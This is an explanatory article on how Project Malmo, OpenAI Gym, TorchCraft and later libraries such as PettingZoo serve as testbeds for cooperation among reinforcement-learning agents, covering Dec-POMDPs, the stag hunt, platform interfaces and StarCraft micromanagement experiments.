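# Project Malmo, OpenAI Gym and TorchCraft as testbeds for cooperation among reinforcement-learning agents

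## Reinforcement learning with several agents, and the three platforms

Project Malmo, OpenAI Gym and TorchCraft are platforms for training and testing learning agents, meaning software that runs a simulated world and connects agents to it. All three came out in 2016. Microsoft's Malmo works inside Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. Facebook's TorchCraft links a machine-learning library to the strategy game StarCraft: Brood War. OpenAI's Gym provides a common interface to tasks ranging from textbook control problems to Atari games. Researchers have used these platforms, and software that grew out of them, to study how several learning agents come to cooperate and how they fail to.

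### From one learner to several

All of this work uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward. For example, when someone learns to row a boat across a lake, the rower is the agent, and the boat, the water and the wind are the environment. An observation is what the rower sees at any moment, such as the wake and the shore behind him. The full state of the environment also includes the jetty ahead, which he cannot see because he sits facing backwards. Each stroke is an action. The reward is a number that scores what has just happened, such as minus one for every minute on the water and plus fifty for landing. One crossing is an episode. The policy is the rule the rower uses to choose his next stroke from what he observes, and learning means changing that rule to increase the total reward.

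The usual model for one agent that sees the full state is the Markov decision process. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state, a reward function, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the model assumes the next state depends only on the current state and action. The partially observable version, the POMDP, is for agents like the rower, who sees only part of the state.

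Now put a second rower in the boat and give each of them one oar. Both want the same quick crossing, and neither sees everything. They are a small instance of a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, the standard model of a team that shares one reward while each agent sees only part of the state. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, writes it as a tuple of nine elements. With one letter changed for clarity, it is

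⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Ωᵢ}, O, H, γ⟩

- I is the set of agents, here the two rowers.
- S is the set of states, with a probability for each possible starting state.
- Aᵢ is the set of actions open to agent i. One action from every agent makes up a joint action, **a**.
- T(s, **a**, s′) is the probability that joint action **a** in state s leads to state s′.
- R(s, **a**) is the reward for that joint action in that state. There is one R for the whole team, and this shared reward is what makes the problem cooperative.
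- Ωᵢ is the set of observations that agent i can receive.
- O(**a**, s′, **o**) is the probability that the agents receive the joint observation **o** after **a** has led to s′.
- H is the horizon, the number of steps in an episode.
- γ is the discount factor, between 0 and 1.

A solution is a joint policy, which consists of one local policy per agent. Each local policy maps that agent's own history of actions and observations to its next action, so it cannot depend on anything that only another agent has observed.

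That restriction makes the best joint policy much harder to find. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, a reposting of work from the early 2000s, give the example of two robots that lose time for pushing a box when they stop to exchange messages. They proved that finding the best joint policy over a finite horizon is complete for nondeterministic exponential time even with two agents, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time. Their proof uses a task based on a tiling puzzle. Each agent sees one position on a grid and names a tile for it without knowing the other agent's position, and the team avoids a penalty only if the two tiles could belong to one consistent tiling. Since any pair of positions may come up, the agents must agree on a consistent tiling of the whole grid before they start.

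By Amato's rough count, an agent with two actions, two possible observations and a horizon of four has about 2^16 (65,536) deterministic policies, and a pair of such agents has about 4.3 billion joint policies to search. These are worst-case results, though, and a particular Dec-POMDP can be easy to solve.

The Markov game is a more general model for games in which each agent has its own reward. It replaces the single R with a separate Rᵢ for each agent. Du and colleagues explain the difference with football. Players who care only about winning will each take whatever part the best plan assigns to them. If players also receive a bonus for every goal they score, a striker may shoot when he should pass. If the opposing manager then offers a still larger sum to the first player to score an own goal, private and team interests conflict directly. When a team with a shared reward fails, no member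 has gained from the failure, so the cause lies in what the agents knew, had learned or expected of one another. A coordination failure is a bad outcome of this kind, caused by incompatible choices among agents whose goals are compatible.

### What a second learner changes

Hernandez-Leal, Kartal and Taylor (2018), in *A Survey and Critique of Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the simplest approach, independent learning, in which each agent treats the others as part of the environment. Because the other agents keep learning, the Markov assumption no longer holds for any of them, and the convergence guarantees for single-agent algorithms no longer apply. Similarly, if one of two rowers starts pulling harder, a stroke by the other that used to keep the boat straight now turns it. Independent learners still often do well in practice.

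The crossing time also doesn't show how much each rower contributed. If one rower slacks and the boat still lands quickly, both receive the same reward, and the slacker's policy is reinforced as much as his partner's. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem, and they call an agent that learns to do little a "lazy agent". Du and colleagues add that a learner can hardly tell a teammate's experiments from random events in the environment; a rower might mistake a partner's new stroke for a gust of wind. The trouble grows with the size of the team, and Hernandez-Leal and colleagues cite a formal result that the chance of a learning step going in the right direction shrinks exponentially with the number of agents.

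Another difficulty is that each agent sees only part of the state. The rower in the bow sees his partner's back, while the partner, nearer the stern, sees nobody. Each has to infer the rest from memory, including what the other is about to do. Amato notes that a policy that uses only the current observation can be arbitrarily worse than one that uses history. But it can also work perfectly well if the hidden part of the state does not matter, so a task labelled "partially observable" does not necessarily require an agent to have memory to do well.

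Most research on teams handles these difficulties by removing some of them during training. In centralised training with decentralised execution, agents learn with access to joint information, such as the full state or one another's policies, and afterwards act only on their own observations. Amato traces the idea through Dec-POMDP planning back to 1950s work on team decisions, and says that to his knowledge nobody has formally defined it. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games*, found it to be the dominant scheme in the games they surveyed, though fully decentralised training also appears in some, including Minecraft.

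Agents also need partners to train with, and the easiest way to supply them is self-play, in which an agent trains with or against copies of itself or agents that learn alongside it. Its best-known successes are in competitive games such as backgammon, Go and chess. In cooperative tasks, partners that have learned together share habits, so they may come to rely on cues that a new partner would not notice.

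### The stag hunt

An agent may have reason not to cooperate even when it has a good partner and a clear view. The standard illustration is the stag hunt, a game in which acting together brings the largest reward but a safe individual choice guarantees a smaller one. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, takes the game from Rousseau's story of hunters who need each other to catch a deer but may each be tempted to chase a passing hare. He finds the same structure in Hume's example of two men in a rowing boat, who get across only if both row, so a man who rows alone wastes his effort.

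Suppose that joint success pays s, the safe choice pays h whatever the partner does, a lone attempt pays nothing, and s is greater than h, which is greater than zero. Let p be the probability that the partner makes the attempt. Then

- attempting the joint action pays p × s + (1 − p) × 0 = ps on average;
- the safe choice pays h.

Hunting stag is worth attempting only if ps > h, or p > h/s. Skyrms uses payoffs of 4, 3 and 0, which put the threshold at 3/4. A player who thinks his partner is equally likely to hunt stag or hare will therefore hunt hare, though both players would be better off hunting stag together. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither player gains by changing his choice alone.

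The rule is a special case of an inequality in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017), which allows a lone attempt to have a nonzero payoff g. If the safe payoff h is constant, the threshold becomes (h − g)/(s − g), so a penalty for acting alone raises it. For example, if the payoff is 2 for joint success and 1 for the safe choice, the threshold is 1/2 when a lone attempt yields 0 and 3/4 when it yields −2. (The paper uses h for the joint payoff instead, and one of its footnotes reverses the condition for which choice is less risky.) Hunters also need more confidence in each other when more of them must turn up. If five hunters must all turn up and each does so independently, a hunter facing Skyrms's payoffs needs about 93% confidence in each of the other four.

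The threshold also explains why learners tend towards the safe choice. In Peysakhovich and Lerer's account, each agent starts with a belief about its partner, acts on it, and updates it after seeing what the partner does. Two agents that both start above the threshold reinforce each other's confidence and settle on stag, while two that start below it settle on hare. When a little doubt makes one agent play safe, the other has reason to doubt it too. In their experiments, pairs of selfish learners often ended on the safe choice. Making an agent "prosocial", by counting its partner's reward in its own, helped. With two players, changing one worked almost as well as changing both, but in some five-player games even several prosocial agents made no difference.

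A fully shared reward lowers the threshold further. If both players receive the sum of their payoffs in the simple version of the game, the same calculation gives a threshold of h/(2s), half what it was, or 3/8 with Skyrms's numbers. Players who share every reward can therefore still have good reason to hunt hare, if each thinks the other's chance of hunting stag is below that threshold.

### Three claims that a score can blur

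The equilibrium with the higher payoff can be less robust to changes in a partner's behaviour. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) reports a repeated stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 2 and 0, in which one parameter sets how strongly the learners avoid risk. In self-play, the less cautious pairs settled on stag and earned team returns near 60, while the cautious pairs settled on hare and earned about 20. When the experimenters then perturbed the partner's behaviour, the stag hunters lost a large share of their return and the hare hunters lost hardly any. By the rule above, the threshold in this game is exactly one half, so neither choice is risk dominant on the usual definition, although the paper applies that term to hare. The stag equilibrium was therefore fragile even in an evenly balanced game.

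The stag-hunting pairs had scored well and, in choosing stag together, had coordinated. It did not follow that they would coordinate with anyone else. These are separate claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- **The team scored well.** The return from ordinary episodes settles this.
- **The agents coordinated.** This requires showing that the result depended on how their choices fitted together, for example by altering what one agent can see or do and watching the effect on the others.
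- **The agents would coordinate with others.** Only a trial with an unfamiliar partner, one the agent did not meet in training, can support this.

*Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes all three in a small game built for the purpose. Four agents each choose an action and predict the actions of the others, and the shared reward is the accuracy of the predictions. Each agent normally sees what its two neighbours did on the previous step. Agents with memory and these observations scored 9.97, close to the best possible. Agents that received no observations at all, not even of their own past actions, still scored 8.94 because they had converged on fixed habits that made everyone easy to predict. Their choices fitted together, which is coordination of a sort, but no agent was responding to another. When the researchers replaced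 two of the four agents with agents following fixed policies, the score fell to 4.80 for the team with observations and 4.57 for the team without.

The learning method could do better on a different task, and the task determined which skill the agents acquired. The same researchers trained agents from scratch alongside two partners that repeated cycles of actions, starting each episode at a random point. No prior convention could help, and the agents with memory learned to work out the cycle from what they saw, while the blind ones failed. One purpose-built game is not enough to establish how common such shortcuts are, but Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, later examined 37 widely used scenarios and found that policies without memory did as well as policies with it in more than half of them.

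### The platforms and the tasks built on them

What researchers can learn about cooperation from a platform depends heavily on the tasks people build with it. A task is one configuration of a platform, with a goal, a number of agents and a reward. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of scoring. Minecraft under Malmo is not a task or a benchmark until someone specifies what the agents are to do and what counts as success.

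*A New AI Evaluation Cosmos* (Hernández-Orallo, Baroni and colleagues, 2017), a report in *AI Magazine*, is an early survey of all three platforms. Two of its nine authors worked for companies behind the platforms. Katja Hofmann, of Microsoft Research, had co-written the paper that introduced Malmo, and Marco Baroni worked at Facebook. The report describes the platforms as follows.

- **Project Malmo** gives users complete freedom to build three-dimensional environments in Minecraft, for tasks that range from navigation and survival to collaboration. Researchers later used that freedom to set up stag hunts.
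- **OpenAI Gym** combines a collection of tasks with an open-source interface and, at the time, a web service for comparing algorithms. The report describes its environments as POMDPs, the single-agent model, so an experimenter who wants a team has to add one.
- **TorchCraft** connects the Torch machine-learning library to StarCraft: Brood War. What interested the report's authors was the layering of actions, since an order as simple as attacking a base breaks down into many clicks, camera movements and decisions about resources.

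Malmo's is the only one of the three descriptions that mentions collaboration. The Malmo paper is about general intelligence, and its concern is how test tasks are selected. It calls the tasks available at the time "just an unstructured collection of tasks with no clear criteria for inclusion" or for relative weight. It argues that claiming a system does well across all tasks is meaningless without a distribution specifying how much each task counts, and it compares the state of the field to the early years of psychological testing. It proposes analysing how tasks resemble one another, how hard they are and which abilities they require.

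The warning matters for cooperation because an average over many tasks is no evidence of teamwork if an agent can do most of them alone, or with a habit fixed in advance. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also report that participants at a December 2016 workshop generally agreed that systems should be tested on tasks they had not seen in training. That is a sound demand, but it doesn't cover new partners. A team could pass every unfamiliar task together and still fail when one of its members is replaced.

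## What the software lets an experimenter observe and control

To test coordination, an experimenter must be able to replace one agent or hide it from another. The 2016 platforms differ a good deal in how easy they make each of these. Their design papers and code show which tests are possible, but not how well any agent would do in them.

### Malmo: several players in one Minecraft world

*The Malmo Platform for Artificial Intelligence Experimentation*, by Johnson, Hofmann and colleagues, presented Malmo in 2016 as a layer of software on top of Minecraft. An XML file defines each task, or "mission". According to Microsoft's *XML Schema Documentation*, the file has one server section for the shared world, including its terrain and weather, followed by one or more agent sections. Each agent section contains a name, a starting position, an inventory and a list of "handlers", modules that each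 switch on one kind of observation, command or reward. Because every agent has its own list, two agents in the same world can see different things, use different commands and earn different rewards.

Suppose a researcher wants two agents to corner a pig. One step then runs as follows.

1. Each agent has its own running copy of Minecraft (a client), and both clients connect to one server that stores the world. The mission needs both of them. MOSAIC's *Project Malmo (Microsoft Research)*, the manual of a third-party platform that includes Malmo tasks, warns that a two-agent treasure hunt times out if only one agent connects.
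2. Each agent receives whatever its handlers supply, such as a picture from its own viewpoint, the blocks around it, or a list of nearby creatures and players with their positions.
3. Each agent sends a command as a line of text. For example, "move 1" means one block forward.
4. Minecraft carries out the commands and advances the world in short time steps called ticks. Each agent's reward handlers check whether anything has happened that earns a reward.

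The handler for this task counts an animal as caught when it has no free block to the north, south, east or west, and a block occupied by an agent is not free. Catching an animal therefore takes four agents in an open field, two in a corridor and one in a dead end. With the same reward, the map alone determines whether the task requires teamwork.

The handler also has a "global" setting, which rewards an agent even if it took no part in the catch. If both agents are given the same global reward, they share a reward as in a Dec-POMDP. With the setting off, only agents next to the pig receive a reward, so an agent that drove the pig into its partner's dead end may receive nothing. The task is then a Markov game with separate rewards.

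The choice of observation handlers matters just as much, because it determines what an agent can know about its partner. The list of nearby entities covers everything within a chosen range, whichever way the agent is facing, while the picture contains only what is in view. An agent with the list can therefore know where a nearby partner is without looking. To test whether that knowledge matters, an experimenter can remove the list's handler from one agent's section and run the mission again.

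Agents can also broadcast text to the other players with a chat command, and a separate handler delivers the messages they receive. But Malmo keeps only the latest observation by default, and according to Microsoft's documentation, an agent will probably miss messages as a result. A team that seems to ignore its chat may not be receiving it, so anyone studying communication has to change this setting first. Another handler rewards an agent for sending a message that matches a given pattern, even though such messages may help nobody.

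People can join too, since Minecraft is a multiplayer game and a person's client connects to the same server. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, describes a 2017 contest in which agents had to work with both artificial and human players. ML4AI's *Guide to developing ToMCAT missions* documents a framework built on Malmo for studying teams of people and machines.

Malmo is slow. Minecraft normally runs at 20 ticks a second. A GitHub user, martinballa, published a modified copy of Malmo with two agents, each trained for a little over 500,000 steps to chase an animal. At normal speed and one action per tick, that many steps take about seven hours. A mission file can set shorter ticks, but the computer has to keep up, and every agent's client also draws its own view of the world. AgentSteve's *Tue May 29 2018* (2018), a student project's diary, reports that smaller images gave higher frame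 rates. CraftGround, a newer Minecraft simulator, is faster in some settings, but it does not support multiple agents or scripted missions, according to the comparison indexed by Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source projects.

### Gym: one action in, one observation out

*OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung et al., 2016) describes a much smaller interface. The *reset* function picks a starting state and returns the first observation. The agent then passes an action to the *step* function, which returns the next observation, a reward, a flag that is true if the episode has ended, and a field for extra information. This repeats until the flag is true. Each call to *step* takes one action and returns one reward, and nothing in the interface identifies which agent acted.

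"OpenAI Gym" mentions tasks in which agents "must collaborate or compete with other agents" only as a future direction. The first release included one two-player game, Go, but the opponent was an existing Go program, Pachi, built into the environment. After the learning agent places a stone, the board it gets back already includes Pachi's reply.

This trick works for teammates as well as opponents, and it changes the problem. Take a Dec-POMDP with two agents and fix the second agent's policy. Write π₂(a₂ | s) for the probability that it chooses action a₂ in state s, counting anything it remembers as part of the state. The first agent then faces an ordinary single-agent problem with the transition probabilities

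T′(s, a₁, s′) = Σ π₂(a₂ | s) × T(s, (a₁, a₂), s′),

where the sum runs over all the second agent's actions. The partner has disappeared into the environment. If the partner is still learning, π₂ changes during training and T′ changes with it, which is the moving target that independent learners face.

A researcher can therefore use the original Gym to study how one agent adapts to a fixed partner. Replacing the partner changes the environment and in effect creates a new task. Gym requires a new version number for any change to an environment's behaviour, as when CartPole-v0 becomes CartPole-v1. Brockman and colleagues were also concerned that algorithms might overfit to the problems used for testing, since Gym had no hidden test set, and they asked users of its public scoreboards to submit code and a written explanation. The same concern applies to a built-in player such as Pachi, because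 an agent could score well by exploiting its weaknesses.

Gym's Monitor tool logged every step and reset and could record video. Experimenters can use these records to plot how the score rose during training, but not to separate one player's contribution from another's.

In December 2016 OpenAI released Universe, a broader platform meant to cover games, websites and other applications. *Malmö* (2016), an article written that month by A2I2, a research institute at Deakin University, reported that OpenAI planned to include Malmo soon. Malmo later gained a Gym-like interface called MalmoEnv. According to its documentation, as copied by Ecosyste.ms, MalmoEnv offers a simpler way to coordinate several agents and most users are expected to prefer it, although Malmo's older example missions do not run on it.

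### TorchCraft: an army, and no agents until someone defines them

TorchCraft lets a program take the role of a StarCraft player, who gathers resources, builds an army and directs every unit in it. Synnaeve, Nardelli and colleagues (2016) explain in *TorchCraft* that the library inserts code into the running game, which then acts as a server, with the researcher's program as the client. In each cycle, the game computes movement and combat, and the server sends the client a description of the result, called a frame. The client feeds the frame to its model and sends back commands. The two sides take turns, so a slow model holds up the game, whereas in Malmo's ordinary real-time mode the world keeps running and a slow agent acts late.

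The frame is a table of numbers. For each of the player's and the enemy's units, it gives an identity number, type, position, hit points, armour, weapon range and damage, current target, and the time until the unit can fire again. StarCraft hides enemies that are not near any of the player's units, but it pools what those units see, so a soldier at one end of the map can respond to an enemy that only a soldier at the other end has spotted.

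A TorchCraft frame contains no reward and doesn't divide the army into agents, so the experimenter has to define the reward and the agents. A simple reward for a battle would be the hit points the enemy lost between two frames minus those the player's own side lost. Every unit could receive that number as a shared reward. Scoring each unit on its own damage would instead give the units a reason to compete for targets.

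The game does not determine how many agents control the units. If there are five units with ten possible commands each, a single agent controlling all five must choose among 100,000 joint commands at every step. Five agents with one unit each choose among only ten, but they have to coordinate. *Pluto*, a Brood War program trained by self-play, uses a single neural network to run everything from the economy to the fighting, so although it commands a large army, it is not a team in the sense of a Dec-POMDP.

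To make the units into separate agents with partial views, the experimenter must divide the frame into a view for each unit before passing it on, as researchers did when they restricted what StarCraft units see. TorchCraft has no chat channel either. The units' policies all run in the client's code, and nothing in the library stops that code from passing information between them, so a claim that the agents acted independently depends on whether that code kept them apart. But this freedom also makes tests easy to build, because the experimenter can blank out a teammate's entry in one unit's view or give that teammate a different policy without changing the game.

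The library can also store frames from games that a program played or observed. Meta AI's *TorchCraft* lists saving whole game states as one of its two main features. A researcher can review a lost battle to see which units fired at what, but has to run it again to learn whether it would have gone differently with another partner.

### PettingZoo and the order of moves

Gym became the usual interface for single-agent research, and researchers who wanted several agents extended it. Most often, they passed a list of actions to *step* and got back lists of observations and rewards, with one entry per agent. This corresponds to a partially observable stochastic game, a Markov game in which each agent sees only part of the state. The Dec-POMDP is the special case in which all agents share a reward. In *PettingZoo*, Terry, Black and colleagues (2020) argued that the approach invites mistakes because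 it treats moves as simultaneous when the code usually carries them out one at a time.

PettingZoo is a library with an interface similar to Gym's, except that agents act in turn. The environment selects which agent acts next, that agent receives its latest observation and the reward accumulated since its last turn, and *step* takes its action. Terry and colleagues call this the agent environment cycle. This cycle easily accommodates chess, where a simultaneous interface needs a dummy move from the waiting player, and games in which agents die or new ones appear.

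Their main example of an ordering bug comes from a widely used open-source version of Cleanup, a game in which agents earn rewards by collecting apples that grow only if someone cleans a river. An agent cleans with a beam that stops at the first dirty tile it meets. Suppose two agents fire at two dirty tiles, one behind the other. The program always carries out agent 1's action first. In one arrangement, agent 1 clears the near tile and agent 2's beam passes over it to clean the far one. If the agents swap numbers but keep the same positions and actions, the agent that could have reached the far tile fires first, its beam stops at the near tile, and the far tile stays dirty. In both cases, the second agent's action is based on an observation that is out of date by the time the program carries it out. The bug went unnoticed for years, and it would have affected any comparison of how much two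 agents contributed to the cleaning, because the result depended partly on how they were numbered.

The other example concerns rewards in Pursuit, where eight agents chase 30 evaders on a grid. Each agent sees a 7 × 7 area around itself and receives a reward of 5 when it helps surround an evader. The pursuers move first, the evaders then move at random, and the program checks for captures only after that. A pursuer can therefore do everything right and receive nothing because the evader stepped away. Swapping two lines of code fixed this. Terry and colleagues trained agents with and without the random part of the reward, and those trained without it earned about 22% more on average with one algorithm and 16% more with another. The first comparison used four training runs for each condition, and the corrected version did better every time.

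These cases show that errors in the order of actions or in rewards can distort results about teams, but not how common such errors are. Terry and colleagues also proved that any game in their turn-based model has an equivalent in the simultaneous model, and vice versa, so the benefit of their model is fewer programming mistakes rather than new kinds of games. Taking turns lets the next agent see what the first one did, but it doesn't remove an advantage that comes from going first.

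Making agents act in turn can change a cooperation problem. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3 and 0, a player who can't see the other's move needs to be 75% confident that the partner will hunt stag before doing the same. If the second player sees that the first has chosen stag, hunting stag yields a certain 4 and hunting hare yields 3. The first player, expecting the second to join in, can choose stag as well. An experimenter who wants to keep the original dilemma has to hold back the first action until everyone has chosen, which PettingZoo permits. Malmo can also make agents take turns, by requiring each agent to return a one-use key with its command, and the same problem can arise there.

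PettingZoo also offers a "parallel" interface in which agents move simultaneously, mainly because it runs faster with many agents. It lacks the turn-by-turn interface's protection against stale observations. Even with the turn-by-turn interface, the experimenter has to keep each agent's information separate, because a program can read any agent's observation or reward and, in some tasks, the full state. Centralised training needs that access, but a policy that still used it after training would not be decentralised.

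The library came with 63 environments, many of them competitive. *Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) used two of the cooperative ones: Cooperative Pong, in which two paddles keep a ball in play, and Entombed Cooperative, then the only cooperative multiplayer Atari game in the collection. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) also runs PettingZoo tasks. It adds a setting for partial observation, "false" by default, which may determine whether an agent has to infer what it cannot see.

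### From Gym to Gymnasium

Gym's successor is Gymnasium, which Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) describe as its updated and maintained version. It began as a fork, a copy of the code that other people develop further. For users, the main change to the loop is that two flags replace the single end flag. *Termination* means the task itself has ended, in success or failure, and *truncation* means time ran out.

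The difference affects what an agent learns. Many algorithms estimate the value V of a state, which is the total discounted reward still to come from it. After a step with reward r that leads to state s′, the learner adjusts its estimate for the previous state towards

- r, if the episode has terminated, since nothing more can follow;
- r + γV(s′), if the episode continues or has merely run out of time.

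Gym did not clearly distinguish episodes cut off by a time limit from episodes that reached a terminal state. If a rowing episode stops after 30 minutes with the boat two strokes from the jetty, a learner that treats the cutoff as termination learns that being near the jetty is worth nothing. This error would most affect joint plans whose reward comes late, such as waiting for a partner to arrive, because a time limit is most likely to interrupt them.

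Gymnasium remains an interface for one agent. It can run many copies of an environment at once to speed up training, but agents in different copies do not interact. None of its 22 built-in environments, which range from card games to simulated robots, has a task for a team. Towers and colleagues refer users who need several agents to PettingZoo.

### The platforms compared

| | Malmo | Gym and Gymnasium | TorchCraft | PettingZoo |
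|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Number of agents** | One or more, each with its own client | One; any other player is part of the environment | One client commands all units; the experimenter decides what counts as an agent | Several, acting in turn or in parallel |
| **Who sees what** | Set separately for each agent | The agent receives one observation | The client receives one frame that pools its units' views | One observation per agent; a program can also read the others |
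| **Communication** | Text chat | None | None built in | Only where a task provides it |
| **Reward** | Set for each agent; can be shared | One number per step | None; the experimenter defines it | One per agent |
| **Cooperative tasks included** | Parts for building them, such as the reward for cornering an animal | None | None defined; example battle maps | Several, including Pursuit and Cooperative Pong |
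| **Human players** | Can join the same world | Only if the experimenter's code passes on their actions | No provision for a human teammate | Only if the experimenter's code passes on their actions |
| **Logging** | Optional recording of observations and rewards | Gym's Monitor tracks steps and resets and records video | Stored game frames | Rewards and observations available for each agent; the experimenter saves them |

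TorchCraft has the clearest status of the three original projects. Its GitHub page shows that an administrator archived the whole organisation on 17 August 2026 and that nobody maintains it. The main repository last changed in August 2021, according to Ecosyste.ms. The code is still public, but running it requires a licence for StarCraft: Brood War, and TorchCraft's instructions describe setting up the game as the hardest part of installing the server.

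Malmo is dormant, and its code last changed in December 2023. Microsoft had not archived the repository when Ecosyste.ms updated its record in spring 2025, but it had 171 open issues. The modified copy by martinballa still requires Java 8 because Malmo's build tools do not work with newer versions. Gym continues as Gymnasium. The Farama Foundation, a non-profit for reinforcement-learning software, hosts both Gymnasium and PettingZoo, and a new project with several agents would more naturally start from PettingZoo than from any of the three 2016 releases.

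## Training experiments with StarCraft units

Between 2016 and 2019, research groups at Facebook, the University of Oxford, and University College London with Alibaba trained programs to win small StarCraft battles. In this task, called micromanagement, the program controls a handful of units, the game's built-in script controls the enemy, and neither side builds anything. The basic skill is focused fire, in which several units shoot at one enemy until it dies. This helps because a wounded enemy does as much damage as a healthy one. The usual mistake is overkill, in which more units fire at an enemy than are needed to kill it.

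The learners were small neural networks, and their win rates are now only of historical interest. But researchers still divide an army into agents in the same ways, and the division determines what a win can show about cooperation. Only the two Oxford papers report using TorchCraft.

### One controller for every unit

In *Episodic Exploration for Deep Deterministic Policies* (2016), Usunier, Synnaeve and two co-authors gave one neural network a full view of the battle and let it command every unit. They do not name TorchCraft, but they thank two colleagues for work on a "StarCraft/Torch bridge". All six helped write the TorchCraft paper, so the bridge was probably TorchCraft or an early version of it.

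With 15 soldiers facing 16, each soldier has 24 possible commands at the start (eight directions to move in and 16 enemies to attack), which makes about 5 × 10²⁰ joint commands. Usunier and colleagues avoided searching through these by having the network choose for one unit at a time, in random order, so the first round needs 15 choices among 24 options. Each choice takes into account the commands already given to other units, and the game then carries out all the commands together. In theory, the best policy of this kind is as good as the best policy that chooses jointly.

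Exploration was harder because learning programs usually explore by taking a random action now and then, which in a battle scatters the army, so it loses without learning much. The researchers instead made slight random changes to the last layer of the network before each battle and kept them until the battle ended, so the army tried one consistent strategy at a time. They called this zero-order optimisation and compared it with two standard methods, Q-learning and policy gradients, and with simple rules such as "attack the closest enemy". Each win rate below comes from 1,000 battles.

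| Battle | Best simple rule | Q-learning | Policy gradient | Zero-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Marines each | 96% | 99% | 92% | 100% |
| 2 Dragoons and 3 Zealots each | 83% | 61% | 69% | 90% |
| 15 Marines against 16 | 81% | 13% | 19% | 79% |
| 15 Wraiths against 17 | 20% | 16% | 14% | 49% |

(Marines and Dragoons shoot from the ground, Zealots fight hand to hand, and Wraiths fly.)

One of the rules was to send no commands, which left the units to the game's own script. This rule won 81% of the battles with 15 Marines against 16, because the enemy had to walk towards a waiting army. The best learned controller won slightly fewer. When the researchers tested the same controller with 18 Marines against 20, it won 17%, while sending no commands won 63%. The Wraith controller did better in a larger battle, winning 76% with 18 Wraiths against 20, compared with 71% for the best rule.

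### Independent learners with old memories

The first Oxford experiment gave each unit its own agent. For *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017) extended TorchCraft to control several agents and staged battles of three Marines against three and five against five. Each agent saw only the part of the map around its unit, including the distance, relative position, health and weapon state of the units there. All agents shared a reward for damage to the enemy and for the team's remaining health at the end of the battle.

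The agents were independent learners, and the experiment concerned the difficulty such agents have with experience replay. Deep Q-learning normally relies on this method, which stores past steps and trains on them repeatedly. When teammates are learning too, the stored steps reflect how they used to behave. An agent may learn from an old episode that advancing is fatal, when it was fatal only because its teammates were then wandering at random.

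Foerster and colleagues tried two remedies:

- **Importance weights** make a stored step count for less if the teammates would now be unlikely to act as they did then. For example, if a single teammate took an action with probability 0.5 at the time and would now take it with probability 0.05, the step gets a weight of 0.05/0.5, or one tenth, before some rescaling.
- **Fingerprints** add two numbers to every observation: how far training had progressed and how often agents were acting at random. The agent can then learn that the same situation had a different value early in training.

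Agents without any replay did poorly in both battles, and plain replay did better. For networks without memory, fingerprints improved greatly on plain replay, while importance weights helped only a little. For networks with memory, fingerprints helped in the larger battle, but neither method helped in the smaller one. The researchers suggest that a network with memory can infer the stage of training from its observations, such as allies moving erratically. In support, they recovered the rate of random action from the network's internal state. However, some of that information may have come from the agent's own past actions, so the test does not prove that agents were tracking their teammates.

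The paper shows that one obstacle to learning in a team can be reduced. However, it presents its results as learning curves and does not compare them with the results of a simple rule, so it is hard to judge how good the teams became.

### BiCNet and "human-level" coordination

Peng, Wen and colleagues (2017) describe a system called BiCNet in *Multiagent Bidirectionally-Coordinated Nets*. They cite the TorchCraft paper but do not say what software connected their agents to the game. BiCNet links the units' networks in a chain that passes information in both directions before any unit acts. Each unit receives a shared observation and its own local view. All units use the same network weights, but each has a fixed place in the chain, which helps to break ties. For instance, if two plans are equally good, the first unit can always go left.

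BiCNet also replaces the usual shared reward with a separate reward for each unit, based on changes in health among the units it is currently interacting with. But training maximises the sum of these rewards across the team, so the units still have no incentive to compete with each other.

The battles ranged from three Marines against one strengthened Zergling (a fast, biting creature) to 20 Marines against 30 Zerglings. In five of these battles, Peng and colleagues compared BiCNet with simple rules and other learning systems, using 100 test games each. BiCNet won 92% of its games with five Marines against five, 71% with 15 Marines against 16, 64% with ten Marines against 13 Zerglings, and 53% with 15 Wraiths against 17. It won every game with 20 Marines against 30 Zerglings, but so did the game's own script and CommNet, an earlier system in which agents exchange averaged messages.

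The paper counts this as beating the other systems in four of the five battles, although one of the four is that tie. In the other three, BiCNet led the runner-up by three to seven percentage points. Over 100 games, each win rate has a standard error of about five points, so any of these leads could be due to chance. A few of the reported rates, such as 52.2%, cannot come from exactly 100 games, so the actual number of games may differ. In the remaining battle, five Marines against five, CommNet did slightly better than BiCNet, with 95%.

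The evidence for "human-level coordination" is a set of five behaviours that the researchers observed in trained teams:

1. Marines moved without blocking each other's way, after often colliding early in training.
2. Units retreated when attacked and returned to shoot when safe, a tactic called hit and run.
3. Dragoons took turns drawing the attention of an Ultralisk, a large and powerful creature, while the others shot at it.
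4. Marines focused their fire without much overkill.
5. Flying transports picked up tanks under attack and set them down elsewhere to fire.

Experienced players use all of these tactics, but Peng and colleagues describe their analysis as qualitative and left matches against people for future work. A behaviour that resembles a human tactic may be less well timed, or may appear only against one kind of enemy. Usunier and colleagues wrote that a human expert can win every time in three of the battles where BiCNet was also tested, and BiCNet won 92%, 71% and 53% of the time. They reported no trial of this, and the two set-ups differed, but the comparison hardly supports calling the coordination human-level.

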